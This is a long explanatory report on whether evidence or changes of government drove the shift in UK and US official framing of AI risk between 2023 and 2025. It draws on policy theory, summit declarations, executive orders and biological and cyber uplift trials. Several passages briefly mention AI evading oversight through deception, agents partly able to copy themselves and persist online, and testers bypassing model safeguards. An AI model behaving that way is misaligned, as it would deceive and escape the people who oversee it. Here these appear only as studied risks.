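# Changes of Government, New Evidence and the Official Framing of AI Risk, 2023–2025

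## What is in dispute, and how could evidence be told apart from politics?

Between 2023 and 2025, the governments that had done most to put the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) on the diplomatic agenda changed how they spoke about them. In November 2023, at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries and the European Union agreed that the most capable AI models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The UK government published the agreement as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). By July 2025, the United States and Britain had both removed "safety" from the names of the institutes they had founded to study that harm, and the introduction to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opened by placing the country "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI.

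Both countries had changed government in the meantime, Britain in July 2024 and the United States in January 2025. The simplest explanation is that voters chose leaders who cared less about AI risk, but there are reasons to doubt it. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, treats the arrival of the Trump administration as a major cause, but also points out that France turned against binding rules for general-purpose AI models in late 2023. That was a year before Donald Trump won his second term, and France's president had held office since 2017. Officials may also have learned from new evidence. The models had changed since 2023, and two years of testing could have shown that the early fears were exaggerated or that they were justified.

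The dispute is about whether official framing was shaped by evidence, by elections or by something else, such as commercial pressure or rivalry with China. Official framing means how a government's documents, speeches and names for its bodies present a danger, its seriousness and what to do about it. A change of government means that a new party or president takes executive power. A sitting government can also change its mind, and much of the difficulty lies in telling the two apart.

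### The terms

Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time. The Bletchley signatories also included some narrower systems that could cause comparable harm, and the UK government acknowledged in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) that the term was contested. Because the definition depends on the date, official statements about frontier AI from November 2023 and July 2025 refer to different systems, so a government could revise its view of the danger without having been wrong the first time.

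Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI contributes to harm on the scale of mass deaths or the collapse of vital systems. Existential risk is the narrower chance that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses control over its future. The word "catastrophic" appears once in the Bletchley text, without a threshold, and "existential" does not appear. The UK government came closer to the narrower idea in its paper on the new institute. It reported that some experts feared a loss of control, in which AI systems act outside anyone's control and control is hard or impossible to regain, and that the consequences might be permanent. A minister can consistently think extinction is far-fetched and still worry about AI that helps someone make a weapon.

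"Safety" and "security" cause more trouble, because officials changed the meaning of "security". *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government's guidance for the Bletchley summit, stated that AI safety had no universally agreed definition. It defined the term very broadly, as preventing and mitigating harms from AI, deliberate or accidental, to anyone from a single person to the whole world. This covered both a biased hiring tool and an engineered pathogen, although the summit concentrated on misuse and loss of control. "AI security" was a technical term at the time, which the institute's founding paper used to mean protecting AI systems from attackers who might steal, damage or disrupt them.

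In 2023 "security" meant protecting AI systems, but when Britain renamed its institute in February 2025, ministers used the word for threats arising from AI. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* applies it to the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks and commit crimes such as fraud. Weapons and cyberattacks had been "safety" matters at Bletchley, so comparing the words used shows a bigger change than comparing the dangers listed. The renamed institute dropped bias and freedom of speech as subjects, though.

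People disagreed about how much the renamings meant. Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary, said that the British institute's work "won't change". Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece, argued that the American renaming marked a deeper change, from reducing long-term risk to putting innovation, speed and competitiveness first. Both could be right, since they were discussing different institutes.

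### The order of events

The table lists three kinds of event. It includes two American presidential orders, Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 on safe and trustworthy AI and Donald Trump's Executive Order 14179 on removing barriers to American leadership. It also includes the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), in which ten countries and the EU continued the work begun at Bletchley. Most of the scientific entries are part of one research review, which the Bletchley countries agreed to and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. Its later editions are titled International AI Safety Report.

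| Changes of government | Official documents and renamings | Major scientific assessments |
|---|---|---|
| | 30 October 2023: Executive Order 14110. 1–2 November 2023: Bletchley Declaration. November 2023: Britain and the United States launch AI safety institutes | October 2023: British government paper on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. November 2023: Britain commissions the Bengio review |
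| | 21 May 2024: Seoul Declaration | May 2024: interim report of the Bengio review |
| July 2024: Labour replaces the Conservatives in Britain | | |
| January 2025: Trump succeeds Biden in the United States | 23 January 2025: Executive Order 14179. January 2025: British AI Opportunities Action Plan | January 2025: first full International AI Safety Report |
| | 10–11 February 2025: Paris AI Action Summit. 14 February 2025: the UK institute becomes the AI Security Institute | |
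| | 3 June 2025: the US institute becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). July 2025: America's AI Action Plan | |

In the United States, the official framing of AI risk changed soon after the government did, but in Britain it took longer. Labour kept the name AI Safety Institute for seven months, then changed it to AI Security Institute three days after the Paris summit closed and less than a month after Trump took office. Going by dates alone, Trump's election is a more likely cause of the British change than Labour's victory.

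### Framing, and two accounts of why policy changes

In the standard definition, from the communication scholar Robert Entman's *Framing* (1993), to frame is to select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more noticeable or memorable. A frame can have up to four parts: a problem, its cause, a moral judgment and a suggested remedy. His example is the Cold War frame in American news, in which civil wars abroad were the problem, communist rebels the cause, atheistic aggression the judgment and American support for the other side the remedy.

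The Bletchley text and the introduction to the American plan differ on the problem, its causes, the moral judgement and the remedy. The Bletchley signatories were concerned about harm from capabilities that nobody fully understood. They attributed this harm to misuse and failures of control, placed a "particularly strong responsibility" on developers, and recommended testing, transparency and shared research. In 2025 the White House was concerned about losing a race and saw needless regulation as the obstacle. It condemned the Biden administration's "dangerous actions" and recommended deregulation, new data centres and exports of American technology.

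None of this shows that the two sets of authors disagreed about the facts. Entman describes an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. When the certain option was described in lives saved, 72 percent chose it, but only 22 percent did when it was described in deaths (400 people will die). Entman also cautions that a text's frame is distinct from its writer's beliefs, and that scattered facts pointing the other way do little against a dominant frame. The American plan's page on weapons and cyberattacks therefore carries some weight but does not cancel the race framing.

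The question of whether evidence or politics drove official language on AI risk applies to its adoption in 2023 as much as to its retreat in 2025. Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, finds that Britain changed its approach to AI in response to a perceived crisis and a framing of AI as a threat to humanity.

Political scientists have two relevant accounts of policy change. In the first, governments learn. *Policy Paradigms, Social Learning, and the State* (Hall, 1993) defines social learning as a deliberate adjustment of the goals or techniques of policy in response to past experience and new information. Hall distinguishes three levels of change. A first-order change alters the setting of a policy instrument, such as the level of a pension. A second-order change replaces the instrument, and a third-order change replaces the goals along with officials' whole picture of the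 problem, which Hall calls a policy paradigm.

Hall tested the idea on British economic policy from 1970 to 1989. The learning account fitted the shallower changes well, because civil servants found that a technique was failing and designed another with little help from politicians. The deep change, from Keynesian economics to monetarism, depended more on politicians. Keynesian economics could not properly explain why inflation and unemployment rose together, and a run of failed policies discredited it. Yet most British economists remained Keynesian. Monetarism prevailed because Margaret Thatcher's Conservatives adopted it, partly for its political appeal, and then won the 1979 election.

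Evidence and elections can both contribute to the same policy change. In Hall's case, bad results weakened the old paradigm and an election determined what replaced it. If the American turn from preventing harm to winning a race was a third-order change, we would expect from Hall's account to find an election just before it, whether or not evidence also played a part.

The other account is John Kingdon's, from his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis explain in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* that the theory is meant for situations in which people can think about the same problem in more than one way. In the theory, three streams run more or less independently: problems competing for attention, policy ideas developed inside and outside government, and politics. Occasionally a "policy window" opens, and a policy entrepreneur (someone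 who invests time and resources in a cause) can join a ready-made idea to a problem.

The Commons Library's *Assessing and Opening Policy Windows* lists what opens a policy window: a new problem or a new definition of one, a change of administration or parliament, or a change in the national mood. According to Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), most windows close before anyone uses them, and the solution may need to exist before policymakers turn to the problem. A new government can therefore act within days on ideas its supporters have held for years. In Kingdon's account, windows can also open without an election, so the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 could equally have opened one.

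### Five tests

No single observation separates these explanations. Five together might, since the explanations lead to different expectations.

| Test | If governments followed the evidence | If they followed elections | If something else drove them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | The change comes after new findings, whoever is in office | The change comes soon after a transfer of power, with or without new findings | The change comes after another event, such as a summit or a rival's product launch |
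| Direction | Alarming findings bring more concern, reassuring findings less | Policy moves towards what the winners already wanted, even against the findings | Policy moves towards the interests behind the pressure |
| Countries without a change of government | They move too, because they have the same findings | They stay where they were | They move if they face the same pressure |
| Reasons officials gave | Findings, and what those findings altered | Mandate, values, the predecessor's mistakes | Growth, allies, competitors |
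| Response of a sitting government to new findings | It revises its position | It holds its position until the next election | It moves when the pressure changes |

The timing of a policy change can be misleading evidence of its cause. Trump signed Executive Order 14179 within days of taking office, too soon for a new administration to have studied anything published that month, which supports a political explanation. But a change that follows an election may have been prepared less visibly before it. Hall describes how British Treasury officials devised a system of spending limits before Labour came to power, then presented it to the Labour chancellor as a solution when a suitable problem arose.

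The direction of a policy change is most informative when it runs opposite to the findings, but judging that direction requires first deciding what counts as concern. Ten days after announcing that Britain's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute, Kyle wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that the AI capabilities most relevant to national security had shown a "clear upward trend" over 18 months. Kyle (2025) was moving against his own evidence if dropping "safety" means less concern, but in line with it if "security" means more attention to weapons and cyberattacks.

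Countries that kept their governments serve as a comparison group because they have access to the same published research as countries that changed theirs. But governments also respond to one another. Kraus suggests that foreign leaders who want calm relations with Washington may hesitate to promote AI policies that differ from its priorities. A country that softened its language after January 2025 could therefore have been reacting to the American election, so a change made before November 2024, like the French one, is more useful as evidence.

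Stated reasons are the easiest evidence to collect and probably the weakest. Shivaram (2025), in *Vice President Vance lays out AI vision very different from Biden administration's*, reported that Vice President JD Vance opened his speech at the Paris summit by saying he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. That announcement set the subject but cited no finding. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), the reasons for the American renaming are complaints about censorship and regulation. Kyle cited public expectations of the institute, rising capabilities and the 2025 International AI Safety Report. Officials can cite research that had no influence on them, so a citation proves little. A failure to mention research is somewhat more informative, though press statements may leave it out because they are short.

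A sitting government's response to new evidence is the most valuable of the five, because the party and the president stay the same while the evidence changes. It is also the rarest, because it requires a striking finding mid-term. Such findings also tend to alarm the public, so the government may be responding to voters rather than to the research.

### A worked example

As an illustration, suppose an AI catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening and would cause a loss of 10,000 units. The expected loss is the chance multiplied by the size of the loss, or 10 units. A safety rule that cut the chance by a fifth would be worth 2 units.

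Government A puts the burden of a rule at 1 unit, counting paperwork and some delay to new products, and adopts it. Government B puts the burden at 5 units, because it also counts losing ground to a foreign rival, and refuses. They agree on the chance of catastrophe, the size of the loss and the rule's effect on the risk. If B replaces A after an election, the policy reverses although nobody has learned anything new or changed their mind about the danger.

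Now suppose that new research triples the chance to 3 in 1,000. The expected loss rises to 30 units and the rule is worth 6, more than either government's price, so both adopt it. In general a government adopts the rule when

(share of the risk removed) × (chance) × (loss) > (price of the rule).

A switches policy at a chance of 1 in 2,000, and B at 1 in 400. When they share an estimate between those figures, they agree on the evidence but disagree on the policy.

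A change in policy doesn't necessarily reflect a new view of the facts, and a government that keeps its policy may still have considered the research. If the chance had only doubled, to 1 in 500, the rule would have been worth 4 units, and B could have accepted all the new findings and still rejected the rule.

Real governments publish none of these numbers. The price of a rule may also include the harm from acting on evidence that later proves wrong, which is one side of what the International AI Safety Reports call the evidence dilemma. A third government that priced the rule at 1 unit, like A, but put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 5,000 would value the rule at 0.4 units. It would refuse the rule too, and an outsider who saw only the refusal could not distinguish it from B.

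## Why did governments begin to speak of catastrophe in 2023?

The governments that brought catastrophic risk into official language in 2023 were already in power. Joe Biden had been president since January 2021. Rishi Sunak had succeeded a fellow Conservative as British prime minister in October 2022, weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A change of government therefore can't explain the first large change of framing. Britain is the best place to look for the cause, because Sunak's ministers set out their views on AI in March 2023 and again in October, with very different emphasis.

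### The White Paper and the speech

In March 2023, the UK government published *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, a White Paper (a formal statement of policy that ministers put before Parliament). The government wanted to make Britain an "AI superpower" and planned no new legislation at first. Existing regulators would apply five principles, including fairness and transparency, to uses of AI in their own fields.

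Existential risk comes up in a text box about risk assessment, where ministers proposed a central team to watch for dangers that no single regulator covered, including "high impact but low probability" ones. Their two examples were existential risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people at most mental tasks) and AI biosecurity risks. They said a pro-innovation approach involves tolerating some risk. They judged specific regulation of foundation models (the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT) "premature" and likely to stifle innovation. They noted that researchers had reached no consensus on how these models work or what risks they pose.

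Specialists at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) noticed the box, and in a response published by the centre, one researcher called the plan to monitor such risks encouraging. Ministers had raised the subject before. In 2019 Boris Johnson, then prime minister, asked the UN General Assembly whether AI would bring helpful robots or terminators. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) recounts that no policy immediately followed.

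On 26 October 2023 Sunak spoke at the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), he warned that AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons, that terrorists and criminals could exploit it, and that in the most extreme cases humanity could lose control of it completely. He also read out a statement from May in which hundreds of experts placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

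By October 2023, Sunak was giving more weight to the danger of losing control of AI, though his estimate of its likelihood had hardly changed. He gave two reasons: the consequences would be incredibly serious, and many of the biggest developers were themselves issuing warnings. The government had called existential risks improbable in March, and in October Sunak described loss of control as the most unlikely danger on his list. He told people not to lose sleep over it and said that some experts thought it would never happen.

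The government's policy changed less than its description of the risk. Sunak said that Britain would not "rush to regulate", partly because, he argued, nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. His ministers had argued much the same in March. The main new measure was a government body to test AI models. In Hall's terms, Sunak added a policy instrument but kept the existing goal of growth.

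### What happened between March and October

OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model than the one that first powered ChatGPT, on 14 March 2023, two weeks before the White Paper. Around the time the White Paper appeared, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training any model larger than GPT-4. The signatories included the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Elon Musk and the British technology entrepreneur Ian Hogarth. Ritchie and colleagues describe how the Conservative MP Damian Collins soon cited the letter in Parliament and said companies should have to demonstrate that their systems were safe.

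In May the heads of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI met Sunak. They discussed the severity of existential risk and argued that Britain could lead an international summit on AI. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published the one-sentence statement on extinction that Sunak later read out. All three company heads and Geoffrey Hinton had signed it. Hinton, a British pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, had just resigned from Google to speak freely about the risks. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted the statement in September.

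In *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023), delivered on 12 June, Sunak cited warnings from "the very pioneers of AI", confirmed that Britain would host a summit on AI safety, and announced that the three companies would give early or priority access to their models for research and safety purposes. He also said that Britain was putting £100 million into an expert taskforce, more than any other government was dedicating to AI safety.

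The taskforce began mainly as a way to make Britain more competitive in AI. In the White Paper, ministers said it would build British capability in foundation models and harness their benefits. When the government announced the £100 million, it spoke of "sovereign capabilities" and the broad adoption of safe and reliable models. Sunak then put Hogarth in charge and turned the work towards safety. The government renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce and, in November, converted it into the AI Safety Institute, which would test models for catastrophic dangers.

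The government's own review of the evidence probably did not cause the change. Officials consulted more than 50 experts between April and September for the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023) and published their findings in late October. Sunak had already announced the summit in June. The assessment was supposed to inform that decision but was finished months later, although officials may have passed on early impressions.

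GPT-4 is a more plausible explanation. It was released two weeks before the White Paper, and ministers could hardly have rewritten the text in that time, so it may already have been out of date when they published it in March. But the public warnings and the companies' meeting with Sunak came in the same few months, and their effects are hard to separate from the model's. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, responded to the White Paper with *Written evidence submitted to DSIT*, which lists heightened concern about societal-scale risks among the major developments since March.

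Kingdon's theory of policy windows fits these months fairly well, because a new problem had caught the public's attention and a solution was already available. In 2018 a House of Lords committee had proposed that Britain host a global summit on the ethical use of AI, although its members thought the real risks were "far more mundane" than superintelligent machines. The company heads had access to the prime minister and linked the old proposal to the new worry. This gave them an opportunity to influence him, but he may have acted the same way without them, since he wanted Britain to be the home of global AI safety regulation and expected safe AI to attract jobs.

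Cheung traces the British change to a perceived crisis, using methods of policy analysis that emphasise the role of ideas. She suggests that the ability to set the agenda for digital policy is emerging as a distinct kind of power, which would help to explain how policy could shift without an election. A study of ideas in one country can trace how a framing entered official policy, but it cannot show what ministers would have done if GPT-4 had arrived without the warnings. Calling the crisis "perceived" also leaves open whether the perception was right.

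Cheung also has a position in the dispute. In *Regulating Generative AI Threats and Social Commons in the Public Interest* (2024), she calls the threats of extinction "purported" and urges regulators not to sidestep AI's messier effects on shared social life, including the press. Her account of the sequence could still be correct. Someone who thought the warnings were sound could accept all of it and describe the same events as a government learning.

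### The clauses on risk in the Bletchley Declaration

In their declaration, the countries at Bletchley first listed concerns including human rights, fairness, bias and privacy, and called them all critically important. They turned to frontier AI only in the fourth paragraph.

The text published by the UK government then names two routes to serious harm, "intentional misuse" and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what people want it to do. The signatories wrote only that substantial risks "may" arise in these ways, partly because the models' abilities were hard to predict. They were worried more by what they didn't know about the models than by anything a model had done.

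The signatories then named cybersecurity and biotechnology as fields of special concern and noted that frontier AI might amplify other risks such as disinformation. The next clause, on "catastrophic" harm, covers both deliberate and unintentional harm, so it applies to misuse and loss of control, but it concerns only the "most significant capabilities" of frontier models. The signatories gave no probability for such harm. They called it especially urgent to deepen their understanding of the risks and of ways to address them.

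They promised little action. They resolved to identify and understand the risks and to act "as appropriate", and accepted that countries might classify risks according to national circumstances. They also recognised the importance of a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation, language also used in the British White Paper.

The declaration's cautious wording probably made it easier to sign. China, the United States, Saudi Arabia and Brazil all signed, and elections cannot explain why such different governments agreed to speak of catastrophe in the same week. Their agreement is weak evidence that they were convinced, though, because signing required almost nothing of them. In *Update on the AI Safety Summit*, technology minister Scully (2023) told Parliament that attendees found misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability particularly pressing, but held a range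 of views about which risks to put first.

### What Executive Order 14110 required

The Biden administration obtained voluntary safety commitments from leading AI developers in July 2023. On 30 October, two days before the Bletchley summit opened, Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which went further than the summit's text by placing duties on companies.

Its main category for frontier AI was the "dual-use foundation model". To qualify, a model had to meet several conditions. Its developers must have trained it on broad data, generally by self-supervision, in which a model learns from raw data without human labels. It must have at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and work in a wide range of contexts. Finally, it must perform very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that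 it does. The order gave three examples of such tasks:

- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically
- evading human control or oversight through deception.

The order thus turns Bletchley's concerns about biotechnology, cybersecurity and control into a legal definition. Nobody could reliably predict which models would have the abilities that raised these concerns, so the order relied on the amount of computation used in training instead. Until the Commerce Department set other criteria, the reporting rules applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (single calculations), or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences.

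The order also covered large computing clusters, those with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. Such a cluster, running at full capacity, would reach the main threshold for a model in

10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days.

The European Union later chose a threshold of 10^25 operations for its own rules, a tenth of the American figure, and only a handful of models exceeded it when officials proposed it. Ritchie and colleagues describe Biden's reporting duty as applying to systems more advanced than any that existed at the time. British ministers had also suggested in the White Paper that companies might have to report models over a certain size.

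Biden relied on the legal authority of the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. The Commerce Department was to require companies to report their training activities, their protection of model weights (the trained parameters, which a thief could copy) and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw out dangerous behaviour. The order did not require companies to pass any test or obtain a licence before releasing a model.

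Other parts of the order concerned harms unrelated to catastrophe. Biden told the Labor Department to write guidance for employers on limiting AI's harm to workers and asked his economic advisers to report on AI's effects on the labour market. He directed the attorney general and several agencies to address algorithmic discrimination in areas such as housing, hiring, public benefits and criminal justice.

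### Kamala Harris and the meaning of "existential"

On 1 November, as the summit opened, Vice President Kamala Harris gave a speech at the American embassy in London. She accepted that AI could enable cyberattacks on a new scale and bioweapons that could endanger millions of people, and said that people called these threats existential because they could endanger humanity's existence. She then asked whether the harms AI could already cause were not also existential for the people affected, such as an older man who loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with fake explicit images, or the family of a young father wrongly imprisoned because of biased facial recognition.

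She used "existential" to describe how badly a harm affected one person or family, while the Center for AI Safety's statement concerned the extinction of humanity. A third meaning came from a discussion at Bletchley the same day, chaired by Marietje Schaake of Stanford University. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs summaries* (2023), the societal risks of known frontier AI were "an existential threat to democracy". Outside the summit, Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* reported experts' complaints that Sunak was concentrating on speculative catastrophes while AI was already causing real harm.

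Sunak's speech in October 2023 was an unusually strong statement of catastrophic risk, and anything a government said in 2025 will look mild beside it. Harris's speech matters for judging the later retreat because it shows that the Biden administration's position was broader from the start. When that administration's successors dropped the language of safety, they dropped policies on discrimination and workers' rights as well as those on weapons and loss of control, and they may have objected to only some of these.

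Harris also announced the US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department set up within the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Britain launched its own institute at the summit. It had the £100 million that had gone to the taskforce, far more than the American institute received. British ministers asked it to "minimise surprise" from rapid advances in AI and to study risks ranging from bias and misinformation to loss of control. Neither institute could regulate companies, so both depended on developers to let them test models, which the companies at Bletchley voluntarily agreed to do.

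### Measurement and warning

The institutes had much to measure. *Frontier AI*, the discussion paper that UK government officials prepared for the summit, described existing safety tests as ad hoc and lacking established standards. The paper was not a statement of policy. Its reviewers included Yoshua Bengio, who was alarmed about advanced AI, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for doubting inflated claims about it. The table lists the paper's measurements alongside the questions it left open.

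| Danger | What researchers had observed by October 2023 | What they did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Rising general capability | Developers used 55 million times more computing power for training than a decade earlier. On calculus questions GPT-3.5 scored below most people and GPT-4 around the human median. | Which specific abilities would appear next, and how long the trend would last |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Models could give some laboratory instructions and help to design and troubleshoot experiments. | Whether they helped more than a web search, because studies had not controlled for it |
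| Cyberattacks | Criminals used AI for scams, and users of hacking forums claimed that it helped them to recreate malware. | How much the uplift would grow, and whether attackers or defenders would gain more |
| Manipulation | In a study of 1,500 people, those who wrote with the help of an opinionated model moved towards its opinion. | Whether future systems would use this ability to reduce human control |
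| Loss of control | AI agents could do some of the tasks needed to copy themselves and persist online, but no system could do it all. | Whether future systems would be inclined to escape control, and able to |

The measurements best supported the general trend that models were improving quickly and that companies kept finding unexpected abilities in them. Researchers had measured very little about catastrophic harm. The clearest gap was in uplift, which is the help a model adds beyond existing tools such as web search. Studies tested for it only later. Officials called loss of control a "hypothetical and hotly disputed risk".

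Where evidence was lacking, governments relied on expert judgement, and the experts disagreed. For its paper on future risks, the UK government collected estimates of when AGI would arrive, which ranged from 2025 to 2070 to never. The paper concluded that there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future frontier AI, and added that many experts thought one highly unlikely. This weak finding is a reason to act only if the stakes are high enough to justify precautions against a danger nobody can rule out. Sunak supplied that premise when he said that the consequences would be incredibly serious however unlikely the risks were.

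Ministers and officials also drew different lessons from the companies' warnings. Sunak thought the developers' alarm gave leaders a responsibility to take the risks seriously. Officials pointed out that many of the experts who expected AGI soon had a commercial interest in it, and that companies attract investment when people think their models are powerful. They thought these incentives were highly likely to influence what industry figures said in public and in private. This is a good reason to discount some of the testimony, but not all of it, because Hinton, for example, had left his job at Google in order to speak about the risks.

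Part of the evidence is difficult for outsiders to assess. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, a report on the risks of generative AI up to 2025 drew partly on intelligence assessments. *AI Safety Summit Policy Recommendations*, by the Australian research group Gradient Institute, concluded that science supported the concerns behind the summit well, and cited work indicating that frontier models could escape human control through deception. That conclusion seems too confident given the published evidence, which supported treating such an escape as a serious open question but gave little indication of how likely it was.

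The 2023 change therefore looks like limited learning. Governments had new models to learn from, and expert testimony is evidence, though weaker than tests. But ministers learned mostly from people who were worried, some of whom had products to sell, and they made their main decisions before their own officials had finished weighing the opposing arguments.

Because so little had been measured, cheap precautions were easier to justify than expensive ones, and Sunak funded testing while putting off legislation. Peter Kyle, then Labour's shadow technology minister, thought this inconsistent. Ritchie and colleagues report that he called Sunak an "inaction man" who had told the public about risks that could end their way of life and then declined to impose binding rules on the companies responsible. In February 2024 the government conceded that all countries would eventually want mandatory rules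 for the most capable general-purpose systems, but kept its existing approach for the time being.

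## Did the evidence for catastrophic risk weaken between 2023 and 2025?

The published evidence of danger from AI-assisted biological weapons and cyberattacks grew stronger between the Bletchley summit of November 2023 and the American AI plan of July 2025. The evidence on loss of control changed less, and experts disagreed about it almost as widely at the end of that period as at the start. Some other fears from 2023 had come to look exaggerated, so sceptics had a reasonable case too.

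Most findings from the first half of 2024 were reassuring, and an official judging by the evidence available that summer could reasonably have concluded that the alarm at Bletchley went beyond it. More worrying results began to appear in September 2024 and continued through the summer of 2025. Whether a government was following the evidence therefore depends a good deal on when it took its position.

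### The uplift trials of early 2024

Before Bletchley, British officials noted that nobody had properly tested whether AI models would help someone make a biological weapon more than a web search would. Two groups of researchers published such tests within months.

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), published by the American research organisation RAND, describes an exercise in which teams played attackers planning a large-scale biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had one of two large language models, the type of AI that powers ChatGPT. Experts scored the plans on a nine-point scale. Teams with the first model scored 0.12 points higher than teams with only the internet, and teams with the second scored 0.56 points lower. Chance could easily have produced either difference (the p-values were 0.87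 and 0.25, and researchers usually look for one below 0.05). The experts did not think any team's plan was likely to succeed.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial of GPT-4 with 100 participants. Half were biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and half had taken at least one university biology course. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half of each group could also use GPT-4. Participants worked alone on five research tasks, one for each stage of making a weapon. Expert graders, who did not know which participants had used the model, marked the answers out of ten.

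Biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy, on average, than biologists without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher. For completeness, the gains were 0.82 and 0.41. None of these gains was statistically significant. Participants with the model were no faster and no more inventive, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift". The biologists had a version that did not refuse dangerous questions, so they probably got more help from it than the public could. But the model could not use tools such as web browsing, and sessions lasted at most five hours, a limit that a real attacker would not face.

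Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, pointed out that with many more participants the same differences in score could have been significant. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose that scores within each group had a standard deviation (a measure of how far they spread around the average) of 2 points. With 25 biologists on each side, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

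2 × √(1/25 + 1/25) ≈ 0.57 points.

A difference has to be about twice the standard error, or 1.1 points, to count as significant. A trial of this size would miss a real advantage of 0.88 points about two times in three. With 100 biologists on each side, a difference of 0.55 points would be significant.

The trials were therefore weak evidence that the models of early 2024 gave attackers little help. Both also tested only written answers, not laboratory work, and OpenAI acknowledged that information alone is not enough to create a biological threat.

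### The interim report and the first British tests

*International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), the interim report of Yoshua Bengio's international review, came out in May 2024, in time for the Seoul summit. It drew on 75 experts and was fairly reassuring about existing models. The few available studies gave no clear evidence that malicious people could obtain pathogens more easily with AI than with the internet. Models could do narrow cybersecurity tasks, such as breaking into a highly insecure website, but the experts found no substantial evidence that AI could automate sophisticated ones. They broadly agreed that existing systems were not capable enough to pose a significant risk of loss of control.

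The experts were much less sure about the future. They found it hard to rule out large biological threats from later models, since hardly anyone had assessed them. Some expected progress in AI to slow down, while others thought extremely rapid progress possible or likely. Some thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention.

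In the same month, the UK institute published its first test results, which showed that five unnamed models had extensive knowledge but could do little with it unaided. The models answered more than 600 expert-written questions in chemistry and biology about as well as people with doctoral training. Several solved hacking exercises meant for secondary-school pupils but struggled with university-level ones. Testers could get round the safeguards of all five with basic techniques.

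### What had changed by January 2025

The outlook worsened mainly because of one model. In September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1, which works through a problem in intermediate steps before answering. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), the first full edition of the review, reported OpenAI's own test results. Graders rated o1's plans for producing biological weapons above plans by experts with doctorates 72 percent of the time. They preferred its laboratory instructions to the experts' 80 percent of the time, up from 55 percent for GPT-4. OpenAI decided that o1 could meaningfully help experts plan how to reproduce known biological threats, and raised its rating of biological risk from "low" to "medium".

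OpenAI had not tested whether o1 helped novices, who are the main worry because far more people could attempt an attack if it no longer took years of training. The model also tended to leave out crucial safety information, such as a warning that a step would produce something explosive. Nobody had published a trial in which novices did laboratory work following a model's instructions. The 96 experts who contributed to the report therefore called the practical value of such help to novices uncertain. In a change from May, however, they saw growing evidence that AI was lowering some barriers to chemical and biological weapons, for novices and experts alike.

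The evidence on cyberattacks changed in a similar way, but by less. In tasks from a competition run by DARPA, the American military's research agency, o1 found 79 percent of the software flaws, compared with 21 percent for GPT-4o, a model only four months older. But in a separate set of exercises, models working without guidance failed every challenge that had taken the best human teams more than 11 minutes. OpenAI still rated o1 "low" for cyber risk. Bengio reported only modest advances in the abilities relevant to loss of control, and the same broad agreement that existing systems lacked the abilities required for it.

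The contributors stopped writing on 5 December 2024. Later that month OpenAI announced early results from its next model, o3. In a note added before publication, Bengio wrote that o3 outperformed many human experts on some of the hardest tests and had made a breakthrough on an abstract reasoning test that he had thought out of reach. He asked readers to remember that AI had become more capable since the contributors assessed the risks. He also said that no one yet had evidence of o3's real-world effects.

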